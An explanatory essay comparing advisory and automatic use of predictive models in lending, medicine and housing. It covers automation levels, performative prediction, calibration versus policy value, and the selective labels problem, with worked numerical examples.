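# Advisory and executive use of model predictions: how failure modes and safety requirements differ

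## What separates a prediction that advises from one that acts?

A predictive model uses facts about a case to estimate something unknown, such as whether a borrower will default or whether a tumour is malignant. Banks and hospitals have relied on such models for decades, and software companies now build them into programs that send emails and move money. In some settings a person reads the estimate and decides what to do, while in others the estimate triggers an action without anyone reviewing the case first.

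Suppose a lender's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 14%. In one version of the lender's process, a loan officer sees that figure next to the application. The officer can call the employer, notice that last year's missed payments all fell during a hospital stay, and lend anyway. In the other version, the lender has written a rule, "decline if default risk exceeds 12%", and its software sends the refusal within seconds. The model, the data and the 14% are the same in both versions, so anything that goes wrong only in the second has some cause other than the accuracy of the score.

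### The chain from data to action

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) breaks this kind of process into steps. A person applies for a loan, and the lender records some features of the application, *x*, such as income and credit history, as imperfect proxies for the person's ability to repay. A model turns *x* into a prediction, *ŷ*. A decision rule, *h*, turns the prediction into a decision, *d*, and the lender pays out the money or refuses it. Later, the borrower repays or defaults, which is the outcome, *y*. The lender can then add the pair (*x*, *y*) to the data used to retrain the model, making the process a loop.

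In a fully automated system, the rule *h* uses only the prediction and is usually a cut-off, such as lending exactly when the predicted probability of repayment is at least 88%. A human decision-maker can also look at the features and bring in outside information, which Pagan and colleagues label *z*, such as what a loan officer learns from the phone call to the employer. Formally, the officer differs from the rule only in having more inputs.

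People can intervene at several points along this chain, and most of those points exist in both versions of the process. Somebody chose the training data and the 12% cutoff, so even an automatic refusal follows from a human decision, though one made for every future applicant without looking at any of them. After the action, a manager can reopen a refused application if the applicant complains. After the outcome, an auditor can compare predictions with repayments and withdraw the model. The automatic version lacks a person who looks at the particular case between the prediction and the action.

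In advisory use, a person or institution sees the prediction, chooses the action, and can decide against the model's recommendation. Such a decision is called an override. In executive use, no override is possible, because a fixed rule turns the prediction into an action with no further judgement. An officer who has ninety seconds per file and needs a supervisor's signature to depart from the score can still override it, but has little practical freedom to do so.

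### Scales between the two

Engineers noticed long ago that there are intermediate levels between advising and acting. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, proposed ten levels of automation. The table condenses the later wording of that scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The right-hand column is an addition that shows where the important break is.

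| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, then a few, then a single suggestion | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person: always, only on request, or at its own discretion | The action has already happened |
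| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The action has already happened |

Levels 1 to 5 are advisory in the sense defined above, and levels 7 to 10 are executive. Level 6 is probably best described as executive use with a veto, because every action goes ahead if the operator is distracted. At level 5 a distracted operator holds every action up, which is annoying but usually safe.

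A single level of automation per system turned out to be too coarse, so Parasuraman and colleagues split the work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out) and let the level vary separately for each. Both versions of the lender's system automate the gathering of credit data and the calculation of the 14% to the same high degree, and they differ only in how far they automate selecting and carrying out the decision. The paper also warns that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so working with a score all day changes how an officer does the job.

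*Software as a Medical Device* (2014), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national authorities, sorts software by how much its output matters to the clinical decision. Software that *informs* clinical management does not trigger any immediate or near-term action. Software that *drives* clinical management guides the next test or treatment, for example by flagging early signs of disease. Software that *treats or diagnoses* supplies information for immediate or near-term action. The role and the seriousness of the patient's condition together determine the software's impact category, from I (lowest) to IV (highest). Software used to treat or diagnose a critical condition is in category IV, while software that only informs the management of a critical condition is in category II, the same as software used to treat or diagnose a non-serious one.

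The forum's term "treat or diagnose" is not equivalent to executive use, as its own examples show. Category IV includes software that analyses brain images in acute stroke so that doctors can choose a treatment quickly, but a doctor still gives the order. One category III example, a phone application that listens for interrupted breathing and sounds a tone to rouse the sleeper, is executive because the only person present is asleep.

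IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) adds degree of autonomy, which the older categories lacked. *Non-autonomous* output helps a user decide. *Supervised* output takes effect without approval, but a user watches and can stop it. *Autonomous* output affects the next clinical step with no user intervention. *Conditionally autonomous* software does so only for some results. The document's example is a program that filters out normal findings on its own and sends abnormal ones to a clinician. Such a program is executive for normal findings and advisory for abnormal ones, so it may not be possible to classify a whole system as one or the other.

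Designers of AI agents, programs built around a language model that can browse the web, run code or operate other software, have produced similar scales. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They describe a hypothetical agent at each level, keeping its model, tools and task the same, to argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent can be made to stop for permission before every step, while a weak one can run unattended on simple sums. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading agents that companies build in-house, adopts these five levels and traces their lineage to Sheridan and Verplank.

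### Placing a real system on the scale

All of these scales describe what a designer permits, but they cover little of what people then do with that permission. If officers accept every suggestion a level 4 system makes, its effect on applicants is much like that of a level 7 system. An institution can measure three things that give a better idea of where a system sits in practice.

One sign of whether a prediction advises or in effect decides is how often people follow it, though the raw rate can mislead. Suppose a loan officer working without the model's score would reach the same decision as the model on 900 of 1,000 applications. If the officer sees the score and still agrees with the model on 900, the follow rate is 90%, but the score may have changed nothing. If they agree on 995, the officer has switched to the model's recommendation in 95 of the 100 cases where they would have differed.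 The share of such cases in which the officer switches is a better measure of reliance. A lender can estimate it by asking officers to record a provisional decision before they see the score, or by hiding the score on a random sample of files.

An officer needs time and independent information to add anything to the model's prediction. If the officer sees only the score, *z* is empty, and the human decision can depend only on the prediction, as the automatic rule does. The lender can easily log the seconds spent on each file and whether the officer opened any document that the model had not already used. The 2014 IMDRF framework lists the user's reliance on the output and ability to detect an erroneous one among the influences on patient safety. It also notes that a fast-moving illness can leave little opportunity to reflect, but it gives no measured rates for any of these effects. Time and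 information still do not guarantee independence, because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

The remaining factor is whether anyone can undo the action, how quickly, and with how much effort and money. The same rule can lead to both reversible and irreversible mistakes. The lender can reverse a mistaken refusal next week if the applicant is still interested, but money paid to a fraudster has usually gone. Reversal also depends on somebody noticing the mistake in time. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes an agent system for mine operations with three settings, which the operator can choose separately for each class of situation. In the first, the agent proposes and the dispatcher decides. In the second, the agent acts once the dispatcher approves. In the third, the agent acts alone within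 a set of pre-authorised, reversible actions. Anything irreversible or safety-critical goes to a human dispatcher. In the current prototype, however, the settings themselves enforce this, and the independent layer of safety rules exists only in the reference design. If somebody wrongly lists an action as reversible, the prototype has no independent safety layer to catch the error.

By these measurements, an advisory system can deserve more concern than an executive one. A spam filter is executive, since it moves messages without anyone's approval, but its user can open the spam folder and move them back. A loan model that formally only advises officers is more worrying if they defer to it in 95 of 100 disagreements and the bank pays out the money the same afternoon.

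### What the score itself can establish

The usual evidence for a model concerns its predictions. A probability forecast attaches a number between 0 and 1 to a possible outcome, like the 14% above. A threshold is the value at which the action changes, and it contains a judgement about costs. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through the case of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons often use a threshold of 10% for choosing advanced over conservative surgery. That means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour, so it makes sense if the benefit of the needed operation is nine times the harm of the unneeded one. In general, the break-even threshold *t* satisfies

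*t* / (1 − *t*) = harm of acting needlessly / benefit of acting when needed.

Refusing loans above a 12% risk of default suits a lender that loses about 7.3 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan (0.88 / 0.12). Clinicians from different countries told Van Calster and colleagues that reasonable thresholds for ADNEX range from 5% to 40%. In advisory use, a surgeon and a patient can choose their own threshold within that range, but in executive use the thresholds have to be set in advance, and typically one applies to everybody.

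Calibration means that forecasts match observed frequencies, so about 12 in 100 applicants given a 12% risk default. Discrimination means that the model gives higher risks to people who go on to default than to people who repay. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer. The AUC is 0.5 for a model that ranks them no better than chance and 1 for a model that scores every defaulter above every repayer. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in a study of 894 women.

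The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the probabilities are badly wrong. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although no woman's predicted risk would then exceed 1%, far below the 10% threshold. A surgeon who read "0.9%" beside a scan of an obvious cancer would probably suspect a fault, but an automatically applied rule with a 10% cut-off would send every patient to conservative surgery.

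A calibration check would catch that fault, but good calibration and good discrimination together still do not show that a model improves decisions. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues found that models can keep strong discrimination or calibration after deployment and still harm patients, because their forecasts help bring about the outcomes they predict. A handover from advice to action should instead be judged by policy value, the average outcome when a given decision rule is in force. The most direct way to measure policy value is a randomised trial, which randomly assigns cases to be handled with or without the rule and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck can be attributed to the rule.

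### Different in kind, or only in degree?

When a prediction triggers an action directly, failures probably have four main sources. Performativity is the influence of a prediction on the outcome it predicts, as when a high risk score leads to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Selection arises because a lender learns about repayment only from the people it lent to. Manipulation occurs when someone with a stake in the action changes the forecast or the facts it is based on. Errors accumulate when one wrong output becomes the input to the next step.

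Feedback loops are arguably not unique to executive use. Pagan and colleagues identify five, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) keeps the same five after a review of 27 papers. All five start from the decision, whether a person or a model made it. A loan officer who charges risky applicants more also pushes some of them into default, and a bank staffed entirely by humans never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. The counterargument is that loan officers have information the model lacks, take time, and disagree with one another, so their mistakes are less likely to fall on the same kind of applicant on the same day.

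One way to decide between these views for a given failure is to imagine gradually raising the follow rate, from officers who ignore the score to officers who always follow it, and then removing the officers. If the failure grows steadily along the way, it was already present in advisory use, and executive use only makes it stronger. If it appears only at the last step, when no one is left who could have chosen otherwise, it is unique to executive use.

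## What happens when acting on a forecast changes the outcome?

Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast about people can change what they do. For this reason, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. Suppose a respected institute predicts a grain shortage for the spring. Merchants hold back stock and farmers plant more, so the spring market differs from the one the institute studied. If the institute corrects its forecast to allow for this, people react to the correction as well.

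Acting on a forecast can push the outcome towards the forecast or away from it, an effect known as performativity. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an everyday example of each. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, it sends drivers there, and the road becomes congested.

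### When can a public forecast come true?

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, published the first formal replies to Morgenstern. Unlike a private forecast, a public one can change events, and they asked whether it could do so and still turn out right.

Let *p* be the published forecast, a number between 0 and 1, and let the reaction function *f*(*p*) be the true probability of the outcome once people have read *p* and acted on it. The forecast is correct if *f*(*p*) = *p*. Such a forecast is called self-consistent, or a fixed point of *f*. Simon argued that a fixed point must exist if *f* is continuous. On a graph of *f*(*p*) against *p*, the curve starts on or above the diagonal *f*(*p*) = *p*, because no probability is below 0, and ends on or below it, because no probability is above 1. A continuous curve must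 therefore meet the diagonal at least once, at a fixed point.

A public forecast need not defeat itself, contrary to Morgenstern's claim, if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Executive use can break this condition. A rule such as "decline if default risk exceeds 12%" approves an applicant at 11.9% and declines one at 12.1%, so the outcome can jump at the threshold, and there may be no forecast that matches the outcome it produces.

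### One hospital, four ways of using a score

Suppose a hospital admits many patients with the same illness and the same prospects. Without a certain treatment 90% of them die, and with it 30% die. A model forecasts the same risk of death, *p*, for every patient. How many of them die depends on what the doctors do with *p*.

Doctors sometimes withhold a harsh or scarce treatment from patients who seem unlikely to survive anyway. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes mortality models whose grim forecasts move patients from life-saving to supportive care and so help cause their deaths. Suppose doctors withhold treatment whenever the forecast risk of death is above 0.5, and 90% of patients die without treatment but 30% die with it. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.3 are then both accurate once doctors act on them. A model trained on years when everyone got the treatment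 forecasts 0.3, so doctors keep treating, while a model trained on years before the treatment existed forecasts 0.9, so they never start. Two hospitals with identical patients and rules could therefore have death rates of 30% and 90%, and both models would pass a calibration check.

The opposite rule is to treat the patients at high risk. In Fybish and Susnjak's example, a high score from a hospital readmission model triggers follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. If our doctors treat whenever *p* is above 0.5, no forecast is self-consistent. A forecast of 0.9 triggers treatment, and 30% die. The hospital retrains on those results, and the new model forecasts 0.3 because the treatment worked. The doctors then stop treating, and 90% die. Retraining brings the forecast back to 0.9 and the cycle repeats, so the hospital withholds an effective treatment in every second period. Each model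 fits its own training data perfectly but is wrong about the next batch of patients.

Now let the doctors respond gradually. Suppose they withhold treatment with probability equal to the forecast, so that a forecast of 0.6 leads them to withhold it from 60% of patients. The death rate is then

*f*(*p*) = 0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.6*p*,

which equals *p* only at 0.75. If they instead treat with probability *p*, the death rate is 0.9 − 0.6*p*, and the only self-consistent forecast is 0.5625. The table shows what happens when the hospital starts from a forecast of 0.9 and repeatedly retrains on its latest patients.

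| What the doctors do | Death rate after forecast *p* | Self-consistent forecasts | Successive forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold above 0.5 | 0.3 up to 0.5, then 0.9 | 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, … |
| Treat above 0.5 | 0.9 up to 0.5, then 0.3 | None | 0.9, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3, … |
| Withhold with probability *p* | 0.3 + 0.6*p* | 0.75 | 0.9, 0.84, 0.80, 0.78, … |
| Treat with probability *p* | 0.9 − 0.6*p* | 0.5625 | 0.9, 0.36, 0.68, 0.49, … |

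Whether forecasts settle depends on how steeply the outcome responds to them, not on whether the use is executive or advisory, even though the top two rows look executive and the bottom two advisory. Software could draw the random numbers itself, with no doctor involved, and the forecasts would still settle at 0.75 or 0.5625. Doctors who are free to override the model can also produce nearly the same trouble as a fixed cut-off. Suppose they never treat below 0.4, always treat above 0.6, and in between treat a share of patients that rises evenly from none to all. The reaction is now continuous, so a self-consistent forecast exists, at 0.525. But within that band the death rate falls by three percentage points for each point the forecast rises. A model that starts very close, at 0.53, goes to 0.51, then 0.57, 0.39, 0.9 and 0.3, and then keeps swinging between 0.9 and 0.3. Executive rules tend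 to produce steep responses because they usually use cut-offs, but the response can be about as steep when doctors all trust the same guideline.

### Retraining in general

A real model gives different forecasts to different people, and people may change their features as well as their outcomes in response. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt, extends the analysis to such models. Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map *D*(*θ*) gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters *θ*. Ordinary machine learning is the special case in which *D*(*θ*) is the same for every *θ*.

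A model is *performatively stable* if deploying it produces data on which no other model would have a lower average error. A company that deploys a stable model and retrains on the resulting data gets the same model back, so stability corresponds to the self-consistency of a single forecast.

The 2020 paper also gives conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a stable model. They involve three quantities:

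- *ε*, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the parameters.
- *γ* measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best value.
- *β* limits how much a change in the data can tilt the error curve.

If *ε* < *γ*/*β*, there is exactly one stable model and retraining converges to it, with each round multiplying the remaining distance by at most *εβ*/*γ*. In the hospital example with squared error, *γ* and *β* are both 2, so the condition becomes *ε* < 1, where *ε* is the steepness of the reaction. In the third row of the table, *ε* is 0.6. The forecast's distance from 0.75 starts at 0.15, then falls to 0.09 and 0.054, shrinking by exactly the factor of 0.6 that the theorem gives as its bound. With the discretionary band, *ε* was 3, so the theorem did not apply, and retraining failed.

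In the proof, changing the deployed model by some amount shifts the data by at most *ε* times that amount, which in turn shifts the best-fitting model by at most *β*/*γ* times the shift in the data. If the product *εβ*/*γ* is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two starting models closer together, and with repeated rounds they converge to a single point. *Performative Prediction* also shows that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions does not hold.

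### Stable does not mean good

*Performative optimality* is a different goal. A model is performatively optimal if it has a lower error on the data it brings about than any other model would have on the data that other model would bring about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner identify two ways to reduce this error. A model can fit present conditions better, which they call learning, or move people into conditions that are easier to predict, which they call steering.

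The hospital example shows how harmful steering can be. If the doctors withhold treatment with probability *p*, where *p* is the forecast probability of death, the forecast's average squared error is 0.3 − 0.2*p*². The error is 0.19 at the stable forecast of 0.75 and 0.10 at a forecast of 1, which is the optimal forecast in terms of predictive error alone. A forecast of 1 leads the doctors to withhold treatment from everybody, and 90% of patients die. The error is low because near-certain deaths are easy to predict. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy would therefore have a motive to choose this forecast, even though it gives the lowest policy value, which here is the survival rate.

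The distance between the stable and optimal models depends on how the data react to the model. *Performative Prediction* proves that the two are close when the data respond only gradually to the model and the error measure is well behaved. When the hospital's doctors *treat* with probability *p*, the optimal forecast is about 0.545, close to the stable 0.5625. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) finds that stability has little bearing on whether the error is low. It shows that, under some further conditions, the error curve has a single well-behaved minimum only if the sensitivity is at most *γ*/(2*β*), half the limit for retraining. In the hospital, these limits are 0.5 and 1. The doctors who withhold have a sensitivity of 0.6, so retraining converges, but the error falls towards the deadliest forecast.

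Checking for stability is also much easier than checking for optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that an institution can test whether its current model is stable by retraining it on current data and seeing whether it changes. To confirm that the model is optimal, the institution would have to know how people would have reacted to every alternative. In practice it usually has evidence only of stability, which looks just as convincing when the equilibrium is terrible as when it is good.

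### What the recent theory adds

For several years the convergence results applied only to weak, gradual reactions, so they did not cover decisions based on cut-offs. This was a serious gap, because schools and hospitals often use cut-offs. In Wisconsin, for example, public schools gave extra support to students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a threshold, and researchers found a jump in the actual graduation rate at that threshold.

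Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that a self-consistent forecast exists if people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast, but they did not show how to find one. Work since 2025 avoids both limitations by letting the forecaster randomise. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however people react, even if they react abruptly. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, extend the idea from calibration to stability. They consider any learning method whose average error, over time, approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If an institution keeps all the successive models such a method produces and picks one at random for each prediction, the mixture is approximately stable, with no assumption about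 how people react.

The forecast at the hospital that treats above 0.5 oscillated because each new model used only the latest batch of patients. If the hospital instead retrains on *all* its records after every few patients, the forecast ends up hovering around 0.5. When the forecast is above 0.5, the doctors treat, fewer patients die, and the average death rate in the records drifts down. When it is 0.5 or below, they stop treating, more patients die, and the average drifts up. Two thirds of patients end up treated and one third untreated, so the overall death rate is (2/3 × 0.3) + (1/3 × 0.9) = 0.5, which matches the forecast.

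The forecast no longer swings wildly and is now right on average. But half the patients die, whereas only 30% would have died if everyone had been treated. The forecast also fails to distinguish between patients, since it is about 0.5 both for treated patients, of whom 30% die, and for untreated patients, of whom 90% die. Perdomo proves more generally that a forecaster can be calibrated, even within every subgroup, and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. In some cases, such forecasts have the largest error of any available.

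Without randomising, finding a stable model is often intractable. Farina and Perdomo report a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard once reactions are strong, even if they are continuous. PPAD is a class of problems, including the search for equilibria in games, for which computer scientists know no efficient general method. The hospital could find its forecast of 0.525 by trying values and repeatedly halving the range because it had only one number to choose. That method doesn't extend to a model with thousands of parameters, which has no such simple range to halve.

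Each trial also deploys another model on real people. The method above needs a number of deployments that grows as a power of 1/*ε*, where *ε* now stands for the allowed departure from stability. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduce this to roughly *d* log(1/*ε*), where *d* is the number of parameters. Their algorithm extends halving the range to many dimensions, and they prove that for high accuracy no method can do much better in the worst case. This greatly reduces the number of deployments for a model with few parameters, but a model with millions would still need far more than the few dozen a year that they suggest a large platform might manage. They also show that when reactions are weak and gradual, an institution that starts with a random mixture of models can average their parameters into one stable model.

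These results all concern whether predictions agree with the data they produce, not whether the people in the data are better off.

### Accurate models that harm patients

Patients can be worse off even when the usual measures of a model improve. van Amsterdam and colleagues work out exactly when this happens in a simple setting with one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no feature of the patient. Before doctors use the model, they treat either everybody or nobody. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose forecast exceeds a threshold.

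The motivating example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a medical centre decides to reserve it for the patients it expects to live longest. Its model predicts shorter survival for patients whose tumours grow faster. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds the treatment from the patients who would benefit from it.

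Suppose the centre has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. In the fast group, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without it. In the slow group, 70 survive either way. When the centre treated everyone, 110 of the 200 patients survived, or 55%. Now that it treats only the slow group, 90 survive, or 45%.

The model's discrimination improves under the new policy even though 20 more people die, because all the additional deaths are in the fast group, which had the poor forecast. For a model that sorts patients into two groups, the AUC, with ties counting half, is the average of the share of survivors who were in the slow group and the share of deaths that were in the fast group. These shares are 70/110 and 60/90 under the old policy, which gives an AUC of 0.65, and 70/90 and 80/110 under the new policy, which gives 0.75.

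A rise in AUC is not always bad news, though. What it means depends on the earlier policy and on whom the doctors now treat, and van Amsterdam and colleagues tabulate the possibilities:

| Whom the model selects for treatment | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
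| Patients with a good expected outcome | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good expected outcome | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example is in the bottom row. The top row shows perhaps the most familiar use of a risk score, finding high-risk people and giving them a new treatment. Suppose 40% of a high-risk group and 10% of an equally large low-risk group would have a heart attack, and a new drug halves the risk in the high-risk group to 20%. Heart attacks fall from 25% of all patients to 15%, while the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. If the drug lowered the high-risk group's risk to 10%, the AUC would be 0.5, no better than guessing. A manager who withdraws models when their AUC drops would withdraw this one, and heart attacks would rise again.

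Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the historical data and remains calibrated after deployment, then for every group of patients either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference to the outcome. Calibration before deployment means that each group's forecast equals its outcome rate under the old policy, and calibration afterwards means that the same forecast equals its rate under the new one. A model that stays perfectly calibrated has therefore not changed any group's outcome rate, yet hospitals tend to take stable calibration as a sign of success.

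The radiotherapy model fails this test because it forecasts 40% survival for patients with fast tumours, and only 20% of them now survive. But this doesn't show whether the model did harm or good, and retraining, the usual remedy, hides the failure. The retrained model forecasts 20% survival for fast tumours and 70% for slow ones. With a threshold of 50%, the centre still withholds treatment from the fast group, and 20% of them still survive. The retrained model is calibrated and self-consistent and keeps the higher AUC of 0.75, but nothing in its current data reveals the 20 extra deaths.

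These results come from a deliberately simple model, and many clinics had mixed policies before any software arrived, so the table will not always apply directly. But the effect doesn't seem to need extreme numbers. In simulations restricted to treatments that help on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, and harm also appeared when the treatment's effect did not vary much between patients. Establishing whether a model helps or harms requires outcomes under the alternative policy, ideally from a randomised trial.

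The harm can also occur without automatic action. If doctors in the radiotherapy example follow the model for half of the fast-tumour patients and treat the other half regardless, overall survival is 50% and the AUC is 0.70, midway between the two earlier results. The harm grows steadily as doctors follow the model for more of these patients, so removing the doctors would only complete a change that began with advice.

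### Advice that moves house prices

The property website Zillow publishes an estimate of the market value of most homes in the United States. These estimates are a good test of how far pure advice can move outcomes, because sellers can ignore them completely. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Interactions*, collected data on about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, visiting each home's page roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021.

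Nicer houses have both higher estimates and higher prices, so a correlation between the two is weak evidence that estimates affect prices. Zillow bases its estimates partly on comparable homes, so Fu and colleagues used the variation that came from comparable homes in other neighbourhoods, which the page had rarely displayed and the seller had probably never looked at. They found that a 1% higher estimate before listing raised the list price by 0.66%. After listing, a 1% higher estimate raised the final sale price by 0.26% for a given list price.

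Zillow also moves its estimate of a house towards the list price as soon as the house goes on sale, and the house can then begin to affect the estimates of as many as 150 others. An estimate that is too high could therefore raise the list price, which would make the estimate look correct and carry the error into the estimates of nearby houses. This makes Zillow's accuracy figures hard to interpret. The company reported a median error of 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for other homes, but part of that difference must come from using list prices that its earlier estimates had influenced.

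Fu and colleagues tested whether errors spread by studying houses that were already on sale when the US government declared a national emergency in March 2020. These houses had been listed before the news, and they sold for unusually high prices relative to their list prices in some neighbourhoods and unusually low ones in others. If the loop amplified such shocks, prices and estimates in the two sets of neighbourhoods should have diverged. They did not diverge significantly, although houses in the badly hit neighbourhoods took longer to sell.

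Fu and colleagues propose two forces that damp the loop. First, Zillow hides estimates that are too uncertain, so buyers and sellers look elsewhere. Second, people trust the estimates less when they can see that estimates for nearby homes are far from the actual prices. The second force appears in the data but is tiny. The effect on list prices is about 0.67 for the tenth of sellers who saw the smallest local errors and about 0.65 for the tenth who saw the largest, so this force can hardly be the main reason the shock failed to spread.

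A revised version of the study, *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022), was circulating by June 2023 and offers a better explanation. It uses Zillow's sudden changes to its algorithm in 2019 as the source of variation, and finds an effect of 0.73% on list prices but only 0.08% on sale prices. With a finer measure of the March 2020 shock, it also finds that the shock did carry over for a while. List prices in favourably hit areas were 4–5% higher than in the others between May and August, but the gap was no longer significant by the autumn. In a simulation of 10,000 homes, an average error of 20% in the estimates took about 60 weeks to disappear. Errors fade because each step passes on only part of the error, and because Zillow averages over many homes, so individual errors cancel out. The first reason is the same condition as in the hospital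 example, that the reaction has a steepness below 1.

A rough calculation shows how much sellers' own judgment helps reduce errors in Zillow's estimates. In the first version of the study, Zillow's revised estimate gave a weight of about 0.72 to the list price and 0.25 to the earlier estimate. If a 1% error in the estimate raises the list price by 0.66%, the revised estimate retains an error of about 0.73% (0.72 × 0.66 + 0.25), and two or three rounds of pricing and revision would halve the original error. If sellers simply copied the estimate, as an automatic pricing rule would, an error of about 0.97% would remain after one round, and halving it would take more than 20. These weights are correlations from a market where sellers use their own judgment, and Zillow would presumably adjust its algorithm if list prices stopped containing independent information. Data from three cities over two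 years also can't rule out that small, gradual errors escape the checks that a national emergency triggers.

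## How does automatic action select the cases a model sees?

The hospital in the earlier examples could count deaths among all its patients, treated or not, but a lender can't observe whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave the name "selective labels" to outcomes like repayment, which an institution observes only for the cases its decisions let through. Courts have the same problem, because a judge learns whether a defendant would commit a crime on bail only by releasing the defendant.

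The other party to a transaction can also select the cases. If a company's software makes binding offers, the people who receive them are most likely to accept the ones that are too generous.

### A mistake that never comes to light

Suppose one group of loan applicants has a true default risk of 8%. The lender has made only 40 loans to this group, and by bad luck 8 of them defaulted, so its model estimates the risk at 20%. The software declines anyone whose estimated risk exceeds 12%, so it now refuses everyone in the group. The lender gets no new repayment data for the group, and each retrained model again estimates 20%. The model's accuracy figures look fine because they no longer include the group.

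The chance of eight or more defaults in 40 loans would be only about 1 in 80. But five or more would put the estimate above the cut-off, and that would happen to about one such group in five. If instead the true risk were 20% and the estimate 8%, the lender would lend to the whole group, see the defaults and raise its estimate. A fixed rule therefore tends to correct risk estimates that are too low and preserve those that are too high.

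Now suppose loan officers make the decisions and override the model for 5% of the group's 1,000 applicants a year. In the first year they make 50 loans, of which about 4 default. Together with the old loans, that makes 12 defaults in 90, or 13.3%. After a second year the total is 16 in 140, or 11.4%, and the model stops recommending refusal.

This evidence has a weakness, since officers don't choose their 50 borrowers at random. They lend, for example, to the applicant whose employer sounded reassuring on the phone. If they choose well, only 8% of their borrowers could default even if the whole group's true risk is 20%.

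### How disagreement supplies the missing comparison

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some human decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 100 applications to each officer. A lenient officer approves 90, of which 10 default, and a strict officer approves 70, of which 6 default. To compare the model with the strict officer, the lender takes the lenient officer's 90 loans, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the 20 that the model considers riskiest. If 4 of the remaining 70 defaulted, the model has approved as many people as the strict officer with two fewer defaults. The lender doesn't have to guess whether any refused applicant would have defaulted, but the comparison assumes that the model would also have refused most of the 10 people the lenient officer turned away.

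The method works only up to the approval rate of the most lenient officer. If the lender has always used a single fixed rule to make decisions, it can use its records to test a stricter rule but not a looser one.

In the same example, each source of data gives only a range for how many applicants would have defaulted if all had received loans. For the lenient officer's 100 applicants, the range is 10 to 20, depending on how many of the 10 refused would have defaulted. For the strict officer's 100, it is 6 to 36, and for 100 applicants from a group that the software always refuses, it is 0 to 100. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* proves in general that the most lenient decision-maker gives the highest lower limit, as in this example.

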